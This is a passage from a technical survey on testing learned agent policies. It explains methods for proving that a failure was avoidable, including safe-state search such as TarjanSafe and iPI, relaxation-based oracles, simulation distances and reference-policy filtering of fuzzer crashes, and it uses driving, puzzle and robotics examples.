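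Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this mistake by leaving such states undecided, but there can be many of them. In Childsnack, one of the puzzle families that Sievers and colleagues used, the final policy failed from 2,493 test states, and their strongest combination of oracles confirmed 3.2% of them as bugs. The rest may be states from which no policy could succeed, or they may be bugs for which no oracle found a better solution.

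## Proving that a safe course existed and finding the decision that lost it

Jain and colleagues can settle some cases that a search for a better solution leaves undecided. They leave out costs and goals and ask only whether some policy could have avoided failure under every chance outcome. Given enough time and memory, a search can prove that such a policy exists or that none does. With an answer for each state along a failing run, the tester can also find the decision after which no policy could guarantee avoiding failure.

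### Safe states, bug states and faults

In this setting, the model lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, so T(s, a) is a set of states. A policy is safe from a state if no combination of outcomes leads it to failure. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it. In terms of the value gap, Jain and colleagues score a policy by its worst possible run:

V^π(s) is 1 if s meets the failure condition, 0 if s is a goal, and otherwise the largest V^π(s′) among the outcomes s′ in T(s, π(s)).

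Here 1 means failure is possible, so V*(s) is the lowest score any policy achieves. A state s is a bug state if V^π(s) = 1 and V*(s) = 0. A fault is a single decision (s, π(s)) where s is safe but at least one possible outcome of π(s) is not.

In the earlier example, the late-braking car stays at 20 m/s until the lorry is 20 m away. Suppose it makes a decision every 5 m and that even touching the lorry counts as a crash.

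| Gap | Result of braking fully at once | Status of the state | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops 15 m short | Bug state | Holds speed, still harmless |
| 35 m | Stops 10 m short | Bug state | Holds speed, still harmless |
| 30 m | Stops 5 m short | Bug state | Holds speed: the fault |
| 25 m | Touches the lorry | Already lost | Holds speed |
| 20 m | Hits the lorry at about 9 m/s | Already lost | Brakes fully |

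The policy fails from all five states, but the last two are not bug states because no policy could avoid the crash from there. The other three, at 40, 35 and 30 m, give a tester three bug reports with one cause.

When nothing is random, an agent cannot recover from a lost state, so a failing run that began in a safe state contains exactly one fault. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) similarly proves that, for agents that operate web browsers, each failed run has a unique first fatal step if the task was solvable at the start and every action has a fixed result.

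After a fault, a run can become safe again by chance. In one task that Jain and colleagues used, a truck must not drive past the end of a line, and its brakes sometimes fail to slow it. The truck may approach the end so fast that one brake failure would carry it over. If the brakes work, the truck is safe again and can repeat the mistake later, which makes two faults in one run. Nearly all the failing runs that Jain and colleagues analyzed, however, had a single fault.

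### How TarjanSafe decides whether a state is safe

Jain and colleagues wrote a search program, TarjanSafe, to decide whether a state is safe. It works as follows:

1. If the state meets the failure condition, or an earlier part of the search proved it unsafe, the answer is "unsafe". If it is a goal, or the search has already proved it safe, the answer is "safe".
2. Otherwise, the program picks an available action and applies the same procedure to every outcome the model lists for it. A single unsafe outcome rules the action out, and the program tries the next one.
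3. If an outcome leads back to a state that the program is still examining, it provisionally counts as safe. An agent that goes round in a loop forever without failing has avoided failure.
4. If every action has an unsafe outcome, the program stores the state as unsafe. If it finds an action with only safe outcomes, it stops trying others.
5. It stores a state as safe only after checking the whole loop that the state belongs to, since part of the loop may turn out to be unsafe. To recognize loops, it uses an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972, hence the name.

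For the car at 30 m, the program might try holding speed first. It would follow the car to 25 m, find that every way of continuing ends in a crash, and store that state as unsafe. Back at 30 m it would try braking, which stops the car 5 m short of the lorry. The car can then remain stopped, which is a loop without a failure, so 30 m is safe.

To find faults, the tester runs the program on each state of a failing run, starting from the end. The program returns "unsafe" at 20 m and 25 m and "safe" at 30 m, so holding speed at 30 m is a fault. Working backwards lets the program reuse results, since the alternatives at 30 m often lead to states it has already examined.

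One safe policy is enough to confirm a bug state. Confirming a fault also requires proving that an outcome of the decision is unsafe, so the program has to rule out every alternative to the policy's behavior.

The caution in step 5 can make the search slow. Until the program has checked a whole loop, it may re-examine a state each time it reaches it by a different route. Schmalz and Jain built tasks in which each added layer of two states doubles the number of routes. With 30 layers there are only 62 states but more than a billion routes, and TarjanSafe has to follow them all.

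Their own program, iPI, avoids this by starting with a complete candidate policy and checking the states it can reach. If every action in one of those states may lead to a state already marked as unsafe, iPI permanently marks that state as unsafe too and changes the policy to avoid it. Each round either ends the search or marks at least one new state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states. When the first candidate is already safe, iPI stops after one pass, as TarjanSafe does when it guesses well.

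### Allowing only a few departures from the tested policy

Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted search that considers only policies close to the one under test. Each alternative policy may differ from the tested policy in at most r actions along any run. If one of these alternatives is safe, the starting state is safe and the failure is a confirmed bug. If none is safe, a policy that differs in more than r actions might still be, so the restricted search can't show that a failure was unavoidable.

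With r = 1, it would miss the bug at 40 m. Braking for one 5 m step slows the car to about 17.9 m/s. If the policy then holds that speed until the gap is 20 m, the car needs exactly 20 m to stop and touches the lorry. Braking for two steps slows the car to about 15.5 m/s, and it stops 5 m short, so the state at 40 m is a confirmed bug with r = 2. Correcting only the faulty decision at 30 m would not save the car either, because the policy would hold speed again at 25 m, which would be a new fault.

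Some bugs go undetected no matter how many departures from the policy the limit r allows. If the agent can stay safe only by repeating a loop that departs from the policy at least once each time, the number of departures eventually exceeds any fixed r.

When r = 1 does work, though, the developer learns that the tested policy can handle everything that follows if it acts differently at one point. (If chance sends the run down different branches, that point may differ between them.) A plain bug report doesn't provide this information. Jain and colleagues suggest using the number of departures needed as a rough guide to how hard a bug is to fix. It is only rough because changing one decision in a neural network may disturb others.

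### How long the proofs took

The experiments covered 13 groups of tasks, including stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole, following another car and driving the truck described above. All the tested policies were neural networks. For the control and truck tasks, Jain and colleagues trained several networks and kept the best-performing one that was not completely safe.

The fuzzer searched for failing runs by starting from ordinary initial states and letting the policy choose every action. When an outcome depended on chance, the fuzzer picked one that brought the policy closer to failure, and this found many more failing runs than random sampling did. Because the fuzzer never forced random actions on the agent, it couldn't create the starting states from which failure is unavoidable that such actions sometimes produce.

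Each program then had up to 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory to decide whether a state was safe. TarjanSafe decided almost every state in a fraction of a second. Value iteration, a standard method that calculates a value for every state, nearly always ran out of memory while still listing the states.

The slowest cases were mostly proofs that a state was unsafe. On the hardest of these, LRTDP, an older planning method, did slightly better than TarjanSafe. Limiting the search to one or two departures didn't confirm bugs any faster and found far fewer of them, partly because the limit rules out the safe loops that TarjanSafe tends to find quickly. It was almost always faster to prove that no policy with a single departure was safe than to prove that no policy was, but the first proof leaves open whether the failure was avoidable.

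TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs. Any failing run that begins in a safe state must contain a fault, so the other 14% either began in an unsafe state or exceeded the time or memory limits. Later work suggests that many of them exceeded the limits. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, used a largely overlapping set of 13 task groups, and in 12 of them every initial state was safe.

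Schmalz and Jain enlarged the tasks to as many as 80 whole-number variables, and iPI still decided almost every state within a second. They attribute the speed to the tasks, in which a safe state usually has a short loop that keeps the agent safe, and an unsafe state usually leads to failure after a few steps whatever the agent does.

To test what happens without such short loops, they added a version of Flappy Bird in which the bird must fly past obstacles forever. In this version, the time TarjanSafe took to prove states safe grew exponentially, while iPI scaled far better. Deciding whether a failure was avoidable can therefore be fast even when the number of states is enormous, but the time needed depends on how easily an agent can stay out of danger.

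### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists had used the same division between safe and lost states for years. *Inevitable collision states* gives that name to states from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever path it follows, given how the robot and the obstacles move. If nothing is random and failure means a collision, these are the same as Jain and colleagues' unsafe states, and a fault is the decision that takes the robot into one.

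Such states can lie far from any obstacle. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, explains that the region around an obstacle grows with the square of the robot's speed, because stopping distance does. The car in the example would need 100 m to stop from 40 m/s. LaValle also describes a small aircraft flying into a cave with a maze of corridors. A crash may be unavoidable as soon as the aircraft enters, so the fault can occur long before the crash.

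LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately which states belong to the region, since a real robot has infinitely many possible paths. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* finds that most approximations either treat too many states as lost or give no proper guarantee of safety. One common approximation is to check a limited set of maneuvers. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a maneuver that avoids the collision proves that the state is not lost, but if every tested maneuver fails, an untested one might still work. The search with at most r departures has the same weakness.

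*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, uses a check of this type. It inserts an object in a car's path and classifies the collision as unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² along that path would prevent it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other were unavoidable by this definition. At longer look-ahead times, none were. Leaving those samples out changed the measured effects by at most 0.2 percentage points. The check covers only braking, so swerving might have prevented some of the collisions classified as unavoidable.

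### Doing without a complete model

TarjanSafe needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action. Jain and colleagues had one because they described their tasks in a formal modelling language. A simulator such as CARLA can generate outcomes one at a time, but even thousands of runs might not include them all. If the model omits an outcome, it can produce a false alarm, because a policy that appears safe may fail when that outcome occurs. Listing outcomes that can't happen can make an avoidable failure look unavoidable and hide a bug.

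A tester who can restart an agent in the middle of a run can look for the decisive step without a model. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents built on language models in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted one agent from many intermediate steps of 47 failed runs, an average of 331 times per run, to estimate its chance of success at each step. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in that chance. The point of no return is the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance was, and stayed, below 15%.

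Four other language models read the transcripts and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 162 steps they marked were where the estimated chance of success dropped most, and at 107 of them it didn't drop at all. Reading a log is evidently a poor way to find the decision that lost the task, at least for these agents.

Restarting measures what the tested agent can still achieve, which may be less than the best policy could. After the point of no return, this agent is unlikely to recover, but a better one might. Shen and colleagues still knew that the tasks were solvable, because they chose only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts.

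### When the worst case is very unlikely

Requiring certainty amounts to treating chance as an opponent. Schmalz and Jain compare this requirement to a two-player game in which one player picks the agent's actions and the other picks the outcomes, always trying to cause a failure. A state is safe only if the first player can win no matter how the second plays.

This can hide obvious mistakes. Suppose the model includes the hidden ice from the earlier example, which doubles the stopping distance to 50 m and which the car can detect only when it first brakes. At 40 m from the lorry, no policy can guarantee avoiding a crash, so the state is unsafe and can't be a bug state. TarjanSafe would therefore report nothing, although the late-braking policy crashes on a dry road too. This would be true even if the chance of ice were one in a million.

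If the car starts at 60 m, the analysis identifies holding speed at 55 m as the fault. Braking at 55 m would stop the car in time even on ice, but by 50 m braking no longer guarantees this. The analysis doesn't report holding speed at 30 m because the state is already unsafe by then, even though that decision makes certain a crash that had depended on ice.

Every bug state this method reports is also a bug state under the definition of Eniser and colleagues, as long as every listed outcome has some chance of occurring, because the best policy never fails from that state and the tested policy sometimes does. Requiring certainty therefore causes the method to miss bugs but not to raise false alarms.

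A reported fault may still not be worth correcting. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road to reach a goal despite the risk of being hit by a meteorite, which nobody would call a mistake. In one of their tasks, a truck drives on an icy road and no policy is safe. They argue that developers should still fix the faults that occur there, just as a driver who can't guarantee safety on ice has no excuse for running a red light.

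Roboticists had the same problem in crowds, where a pedestrian might always step in front of the robot. Althoff and colleagues found that robots that avoided every possible inevitable collision state had to stop and wait too often. The researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimate of the collision probability under the robot's best available maneuver.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities to choose which of an agent's decisions to test. For each action in a state, it calculates the highest chance of staying safe that is still achievable afterwards. The state's rank is the difference between the highest and lowest of these chances. If the chance of ice is one in five, the rank at 55 m is 0.2, because braking there guarantees safety while holding speed reduces the best achievable chance to 0.8. From 50 m to 35 m the rank is 0,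 because the car can hold speed for another step without reducing that chance. At 30 m the rank is 0.8, because braking keeps the chance at 0.8 while holding speed reduces it to 0.

Their program looks up the policy's decisions in the highest-ranked states, fixes those decisions in the model and recalculates. It also computes the lowest chance of staying safe that any choices in the remaining states could produce. If that chance is high enough from a given state, the program has proved that the policy meets the safety requirement from there, without checking all its decisions. The tester has to supply the probability of each outcome as well as the outcomes themselves, and the program recalculates values for the entire state space in each round, which limits the size of the tasks it can handle. Pranger and colleagues therefore also offer a version that groups similar states and tests only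 some from each group, at the risk of missing unsafe behavior.

Cascioli and colleagues propose redefining a fault as a decision after which no policy can keep the failure probability below a chosen limit. A limit just above 20% would move the fault in the icy example from 55 m to 30 m, where the late-braking driver makes the crash certain. They leave the search for such faults to future work and expect it to be difficult.

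## The case for comparing easier and harder versions of a state

Eniser and colleagues look for avoidable failures by comparing how the policy does in a state and in an easier version of that state. This requires neither a planner nor a model of the task. If a driver gets through heavy traffic but crashes on the same road with one fewer car, the driver could have driven better, and a tester can know this without knowing what the best driver would have done.

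### Testing without a known right answer

The idea comes from software testing, where testers often don't know what a program should output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around this in 1998 in *Metamorphic Testing*, a report they posted online in 2020. They use a test that the program seems to have passed to build another, aimed at errors the first could have missed. The two outputs must satisfy a known relation, even if nobody knows what either output should be.

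*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives factorials as an example. If a program returns r for n!, it should return r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. Suppose it returns 3,628,800 for 10! and 39,916,000 for 11!. Eleven times the first number is 39,916,800, so at least one output is wrong. The tester has found an error without working out either factorial, but doesn't yet know which output is wrong.

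A program that returned 0 for every number would pass this check, because 0 × (n + 1) is 0. Satisfying such a relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026, *Gimitest*).

Researchers had already used the technique on driving software, with rules such as slowing down by 25% in rain. Such rules compare single decisions, so somebody has to know how the right decision changes with the circumstances. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking whether similar starting states lead to similar behavior. For example, an agent that picks from a fixed list of actions should pick the same one after a tiny change to the starting state. Other relations allow differences up to a threshold, which the tool sets by running the agent and raising the threshold whenever the agent exceeds it. This assumes the agent is correct,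 so the thresholds are useful only for checking later versions of it.

On average, each of the nine relations detected 84% of the deliberately damaged agents that Li and colleagues created. Most of these agents were easy to detect, though. In Cart Pole, for instance, the original agent completed the task 95% of the time, and the damaged ones about 7% on average. A difference in behavior is also weak evidence of a fault, because even a good driver has to start braking somewhere, and two starting states on either side of that point require different actions.

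Eniser and colleagues compare the success of whole runs rather than the policy's actions. The policy can act differently in the two states as long as it does at least as well in the easier one.

### What "easier" means, and why the comparison proves a bug

The method depends on an exact definition of an easier state. A state t relaxes a state s if

for every policy π_s there is a policy π_t such that, under every random seed r, π_t succeeds from t whenever π_s succeeds from s.

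Whatever a policy can achieve from s, some policy π_t can match from t. The tester doesn't have to find π_t but does need a reason to believe it exists. If t is the same road as s with one car removed, π_t exists because a policy can drive as if the car were still there.

The same π_t has to work for all seeds, because the agent can't see the seed and so can't choose a different policy for each one.

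Now suppose that the tested policy π fails more often from t than from s. Then

P_φ(π, t) > P_φ(π, s) ≥ P*_φ(s) ≥ P*_φ(t),

so t is a bug state. The first inequality is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy fails less often than the best one. For the third, take the policy that fails least often from s. By the definition, some other policy succeeds from t under every seed for which this one succeeds from s, so the lowest possible failure probability from t can't be higher than from s.

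Suppose the policy fails 30% of the time from the easier state t and 10% of the time from the harder state s. The best policy does at least as well as the tested one from s, so it fails at most 10% of the time from there, and at most 10% from t because t is easier. The tested policy therefore fails from t at least 20 percentage points more often than necessary. If the best policy fails only 2% of the time from t, the real gap is 28 points, but the tester can report the bug without knowing this.

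For a single seed r, if π succeeds from s, the definition guarantees that some policy succeeds from t under r. If π then fails from t under r, that run is a seed-bug.

Unlike the factorial check, this comparison shows where the bug is. There is one at t, whether or not there is another at s. But if a policy fails more often from the harder state, the comparison doesn't reveal a bug, because the policy may be doing as well as possible in both states.

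This is consistent with Steinmetz and colleagues' theorem on comparing states through bounds, because the relaxation relates the two states. This means the policy's results from s prove that a better policy exists for t, though the tester may not know what that policy does. Steinmetz and colleagues allowed for this when they suggested that testers might adapt ideas from software testing for cases where the right output is unknown.

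### How the oracles make the comparison

Eniser and colleagues wrote three oracles, which all start from a state that the fuzzer has produced.

The bug oracle treats the fuzzer's state as the easier one, t. It estimates how often the policy fails from t, makes a harder version at random, and estimates the failure rate there. If the harder version has the lower rate, the oracle reports t. Otherwise it tries another harder version, up to 500 in total. With 50 runs for each estimate, a state the oracle doesn't report takes 501 × 50 = 25,050 runs. The estimates are subject to chance, so a lower measured rate doesn't always mean a lower true rate.

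The basic seed-bug oracle uses one run per state, always with the same seed. If the policy succeeds from t, the oracle reports nothing. If the policy fails, the oracle tries up to 500 harder versions of t and reports t as soon as the policy succeeds from one of them. This takes at most 501 runs.

The extended seed-bug oracle handles states from which the policy succeeded. It treats the fuzzer's state as the harder one, makes 500 easier versions, and reports each one from which the policy fails. One successful run can therefore lead to hundreds of reports, many of which may have the same cause.

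*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a thesis that extends this work, used 30 runs per estimate instead of 50. The bug oracle then averaged 10.1 seconds per state in the driving game, and the basic seed-bug oracle averaged 0.4 seconds.

The changes that make a state easier or harder depend on the game:

| Game | Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
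| Highway | Drive along a two-lane road without hitting other cars | Remove a random car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance |
| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft on its legs on uneven ground | Lower the surface | Raise the surface, leaving a safe distance |
| BipedalWalker | Walk across rough ground without falling | Smooth the terrain | Roughen the terrain |

None of these changes requires the tester to know how to play the game well. Enişer also shows how to write the lander comparison in Nomos, a language for stating what a learned model should do. Over ten random seeds, the policy must land successfully at least as often after the surface has dropped as before. With only ten runs, a policy could break this rule by bad luck.

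Each comparison makes only one small change, because a large one would rarely reveal anything. A policy that crashes with three cars ahead will rarely succeed with ten, but it may well succeed with four if the fourth happens to make it slow down. Likewise, a policy that copes with four cars is more likely to fail with three than on an empty road.

This makes it hard to reuse the relaxations that planning researchers have developed. They drastically simplify a hard problem, for example by letting a robot pass through walls, so that a computer can solve it quickly. A policy that fails in the simplified problem may also be reacting to a world unlike any in its training.

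### Bugs that the comparison misses

The car again starts 40 m from a stationary lorry and needs 25 m to stop. This time the other lane is free in state t, while in state s a car alongside blocks it.

One policy brakes at once when a car is alongside and stops 15 m short of the lorry. When the lane is free, it tries to change lanes instead, turns too late and hits the corner of the lorry. Braking would have worked just as well in this easier state, t, so the crash was avoidable. The oracle reports the crash if one of the harder versions of t that it tries has a car alongside.

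A second policy ignores the other lane and always brakes when the gap is 20 m. It crashes in both t and s. Adding traffic or moving the lorry closer doesn't help, so the policy fails from every harder version and the oracle reports nothing. Yet this crash was just as avoidable, and the second policy drives worse than the first.

Like the program that returns 0 for every factorial, the second policy passes because its errors are consistent. The oracle can detect a bug only when the policy does better on some harder version of a state than on the state itself. If a policy fails more often as its task gets harder, as one would expect of a mediocre policy, the oracle reports no bugs, however often the policy fails.

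The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of a policy's quality. If retraining made the first policy also crash when a car is alongside, the report about t would disappear even though the policy had become more dangerous. To know whether retraining helped, a developer also has to check how the policy does on the harder versions.

A search for a better solution doesn't have this weakness, and the lookahead oracle can catch the late-braking policy. But the search has to find a better course of action, whereas the comparison only needs the tested policy to succeed. So each method can find bugs that the other misses.

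### When an easier-looking state is not easier

A report is proof of a bug only if t really relaxes s. Suppose t looks easier but is actually harder, and even the best policy fails 30% of the time from t and 10% from s. The oracle would report a bug in that policy at t, although no policy can do better from either state.

Enişer lists the hand-made changes as a possible threat to the experiments' validity, and answers that obstacles are easy to relax and that the harder versions add them only at a safe distance. This distance makes the comparisons more useful, but it does not prevent false alarms. If an added car makes a crash certain, the policy fails from the harder state and the oracle reports nothing, so this only wastes a comparison. To prevent false alarms, the tester has to make sure that the supposedly easier state is no harder than the other.

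According to Enişer, this holds in all three games because the decisions that avoid a crash from s also avoid one from t. The argument is most convincing for Highway. The other cars in that game stay in their lanes at constant speeds, so removing one does not affect the rest, and a policy that steers and brakes as before will still avoid a crash.

Even so, the seed-bug oracles depend on how the simulator randomizes cars entering and leaving the road. If it draws a random number for each car at each step, removing one car shifts all the later draws, and the same seed produces different traffic. Success in one stream of traffic is then weak evidence about the other. The bug oracle is less vulnerable because it compares failure rates over many runs.

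In Highway, a tester can also check a seed-bug report directly by replaying the successful run's actions in t, the state with fewer cars, under the same seed. If the car gets through, the tester has a solution for t and doesn't have to rely on the general argument. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive, since other actions might succeed.

The argument would often fail in a simulator where drivers react to each other. Removing a slow lorry reduces traffic but increases the danger if the lorry was holding back a fast car that would otherwise reach a junction at the same time as the agent.

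The case for Lunar Lander is weaker. Engine firings that land the spacecraft gently on the original surface leave it in mid-air above a lower one. It then has to descend further, which adds risk because the force of each firing is partly random. Only a crash counts as failure, so the spacecraft could also try to hover until the game ends, but that takes further decisions too. Extra height gives it more time to slow down, which makes the relation plausible, but repeating the same decisions isn't enough to prove it.

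The same decisions don't always work in BipedalWalker either. A step timed for a bump may come at the wrong moment on flat ground and make the robot fall. The relation still holds in most cases because nothing in this game is random once the terrain and the robot's starting position are fixed. Without randomness, t relaxes s whenever some policy can succeed from t, so it is enough that the robot can cross the smoother ground by some set of movements. That seems safe to assume if the robot starts upright. If it is already toppling, a bump might catch its foot and prevent a fall that would happen on flat ground.

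Taken literally, this means that in a task without randomness all solvable states relax each other, however different they look. A tester could compare a crash on one road with a successful drive on a completely different one, but only by already knowing that the first road is solvable, which is what the tester is trying to find out. A relation is useful only if it lets the tester infer from a success in one state that the other is solvable too.

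Eniser and colleagues suggest several other changes for tasks with limited resources or time, such as adding fuel, postponing a deadline or lengthening the period in which an action is possible. They expect that software could generate these changes without knowing anything else about the task. The changes usually make a task easier, but a fuller tank makes a spacecraft harder to stop if the simulator models the fuel's weight.

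Gross and colleagues built Gimitest, an open-source tool for testing trained agents in several ways, and used it to apply the method to Cart Pole. Their easier version of a state has the pole closer to vertical. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the harder starting state but not from the easier one.

A smaller angle does not always make the task easier, because the pole may already be moving. Suppose the pole leans to the right and is swinging quickly to the left. The cart has the whole swing to stop the pole before it tips too far to the left. If the tester places the pole upright without changing its speed, the pole has less distance left to swing, and the cart may not be able to stop it in time.

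The reports are sound if every starting state was solvable, which is likely if the poles were nearly upright and moving slowly. But in that case, an oracle that reports every failure would have done better, because it would also catch the cases where the policy fails from both the easier and the harder state. The comparison is useful when the tester doesn't know whether the starting states are solvable, which is also when it matters most that the relaxation is sound.

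### Deriving the relation automatically

Eisenhut and colleagues replace the tester's judgment with a relation that a program derives from the task description. They start from simulation, a standard idea in computer science. A state t simulates a state s if, for every action that leads from s to a state s′, some action leads from t to a state t′ that simulates s′. An agent can therefore do from t anything it can do from s.

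Their version measures how much easier or harder one state is than another. They work with tasks in which each action has a cost and nothing is random, and calculate a number D(s, t) that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ V*(s) − V*(t),

where V* is the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal. If D(s, t) is 3, then t is cheaper to solve than s by at least 3. If D(s, t) is −2, t may be more expensive, but by no more than 2. If the program can't establish any limit, D(s, t) is −∞ and the tester learns nothing from the comparison.

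A state t is a bug state if the policy's costs satisfy V^π(s) − V^π(t) < D(s, t), provided that the policy reaches the goal from s and D(s, t) is not −∞. The proof is again a chain:

V*(t) ≤ V*(s) − D(s, t) ≤ V^π(s) − D(s, t) < V^π(t).

For example, suppose that t has an obstacle that s lacks, and that a robot can always get around it at an extra cost of at most 2, so D(s, t) is −2. If the tested policy reaches the goal from s at a cost of 10, some policy can reach it from t at a cost of at most 12. If the tested policy's cost from t is 15, at least 3 of that is avoidable.

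Here s is the easier of the two states, so the method of Eniser and colleagues could not draw any conclusion from the policy's worse result on t. Knowing how much harder t can be makes the comparison informative, which partly solves the problem of missing consistently weak policies. If the robot reaches the goal from s but gets stuck at the obstacle in t, the oracle reports a bug. The oracle still misses a policy that never reaches the goal from any related state, because there is no success to compare against.

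To calculate D, the program divides the variables that describe the task into groups, calculates a value for each group separately and adds the values. It does most of this calculation once, before testing begins, so comparing two states during testing takes only a sum.

Eisenhut and colleagues used D in two kinds of oracle. The first, like those of Eniser and colleagues, changes the state under test and runs the policy again. It changes one variable at a time and tries at most ten versions, because the tested neural networks are slow to choose an action.

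The second oracle stores the lowest-cost solution known for each state it has seen. At first these costs come from the policy's own runs. Whenever the oracle finds a lower cost for one state, it uses D to lower the known costs of related states, and also updates earlier states on the same run. If a state's known cost drops below the cost of the policy's own solution, the oracle reports a bug, possibly long after testing that state. The oracle can also store solutions found by a planner, so a single long search may reveal bugs in many states.

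They tested these oracles on the puzzle families and policies from Steinmetz and colleagues, with four hours per puzzle. The table gives the share of test states that different oracles confirmed as bugs in six of the nine families. The search column gives the results for Aras combined with a fast planner.

| Puzzle family | Ten changed versions | Stored costs, no search | Search only | Stored costs and search | Any oracle in the study |
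|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 35.6% |

These are percentages of all the states tested, many of which may not be bugs. The last column gives a lower bound on how many bugs there were to find. In Satellite, comparing each state with ten changed versions found nearly three quarters of the known bugs. In Gripper it found about an eighth, and in Matching Blocksworld hardly any. This is partly because ten comparisons per state is few; Eniser and colleagues allowed 500. Some policies may also be wasteful to a similar degree in related states, so more comparisons would not help much. The experiment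 doesn't separate these two explanations.

Search alone found at least as many bugs as either method without search in all six families, but it was slower. When Eisenhut and colleagues added a short search of at most 1,000 steps to the stored costs, the combined oracle usually found its first bugs sooner than the oracles that relied on longer searches. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, none of those oracles overtook it in the first half hour. This speed makes comparison attractive to a developer who is waiting for bugs to fix.

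Combining the stored costs with search worked best overall. The combination confirmed at least as many bugs as either method alone in all nine families, and more than either in five. Blocksworld was the only family where another oracle found more.

All this requires a logical description of the task from which a program can calculate D. Eisenhut and colleagues leave extending it to tasks with randomness for future work. A tester using a driving simulator or a simulated robot still has to choose the changes by hand and give a convincing reason why each one makes the task no harder.

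## The case for judging an agent by what another agent can do

A tester can also settle whether a failure was avoidable by running a second agent from the same starting state. If this agent, the reference policy, succeeds where the tested agent failed, the failure was avoidable. The reference policy doesn't have to be optimal. In terms of failure probabilities,

P_φ(π, s) > P_φ(π_ref, s) ≥ P*_φ(s),

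so s is a bug state whenever the tested policy π fails from it more often than the reference policy π_ref. If the reference policy fails just as often, the tester learns nothing. The state may be hopeless, or both agents may be bad at it.

This method detects the fault in the car that always brakes 20 m from the lorry, which a comparison with harder versions of the same state did not detect. A reference policy that brakes 30 m from the lorry stops 5 m short of it. This proves that the crash from 40 m was avoidable, however badly the tested car drives in other situations. But a reference policy that brakes at 22 m would also crash, and the tester would then have no grounds for reporting a fault.

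Most of the effort goes into finding or training a second agent. Running it adds little computation, because only failures need a second run. An agent that fails 7% of the time needs about 7% more runs, whereas the seed-bug oracle of Eniser and colleagues may need 500 extra runs for a single failure.

### Filtering a fuzzer's crashes

Kang and colleagues used reference policies to compare five fuzzers and random testing on three tasks. They chose tested agents that rarely failed, so that weak agents would not hide the differences between fuzzers. They used the agents with the lowest failure rates in random testing as reference policies.

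| Task | Failure rate of the tested agent | Failure rate of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

In Mountain Car and BipedalWalker the two agents had learned with different algorithms, which makes it less likely that they share the same weaknesses.

Each fuzzer ran for 12 hours, five times per task. The next table gives the average number of distinct crashes that passed the filter. QDFuzz searches for failures in which the agent behaves in different ways, G-Model uses a generative model to produce unusual starting states, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. MDPFuzz is the version updated after the replication by Mazouni and colleagues.

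| Fuzzer | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks, largely because it is fast. In BipedalWalker it tried about 359,000 starting states, compared with about 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz. Its lead in CARLA is less certain, since its count there varied widely between the five repeats. The counts also include many near-copies, because two crashes count as distinct if their starting states or paths differ at all. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by behavior, MDPFuzz's formed only two groups, compared with about ten for G-Model.

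In He and colleagues' BipedalWalker tests, CureFuzz found five times as many crashes as MDPFuzz, whereas here MDPFuzz found twelve times as many as CureFuzz. The filter is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the reference policy for BipedalWalker never failed in random testing, so few crashes would have been filtered out. Kang and colleagues point instead to the way CureFuzz discards starting states, which left it with none left to try after less than eight hours.

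They do not report how many crashes the filter removed, but their failure rates set a rough limit for random testing in CARLA. The reference policy failed in 2.5% of runs and the tested agent in 7.2%, so even if the agent had failed from every state that defeated the reference policy, the filter would have removed at most about 35% of its crashes. The true share was probably smaller, since 6.6% of the random tests still produced a crash that passed the filter. That is close to the unfiltered rate of 7.2%, which comes from only 1,000 runs. The limit doesn't apply to the other fuzzers, because a tool that seeks out difficult states may find many more that defeat both agents. Without the unfiltered counts, nobody can tell whether the filter changed the ranking of the fuzzers.

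Chance can also make the filter count an unavoidable crash as a fault. On the road with hidden ice, even the best driver crashes from 40 m in one run out of five. The error occurs when the tested agent meets ice and the reference policy then gets a dry road. Giving both agents the same random seed prevents this, but Mazouni and colleagues could not control all the randomness in CARLA. The alternative is to run both agents many times and compare their failure rates.

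### Rewinding a crash by two seconds

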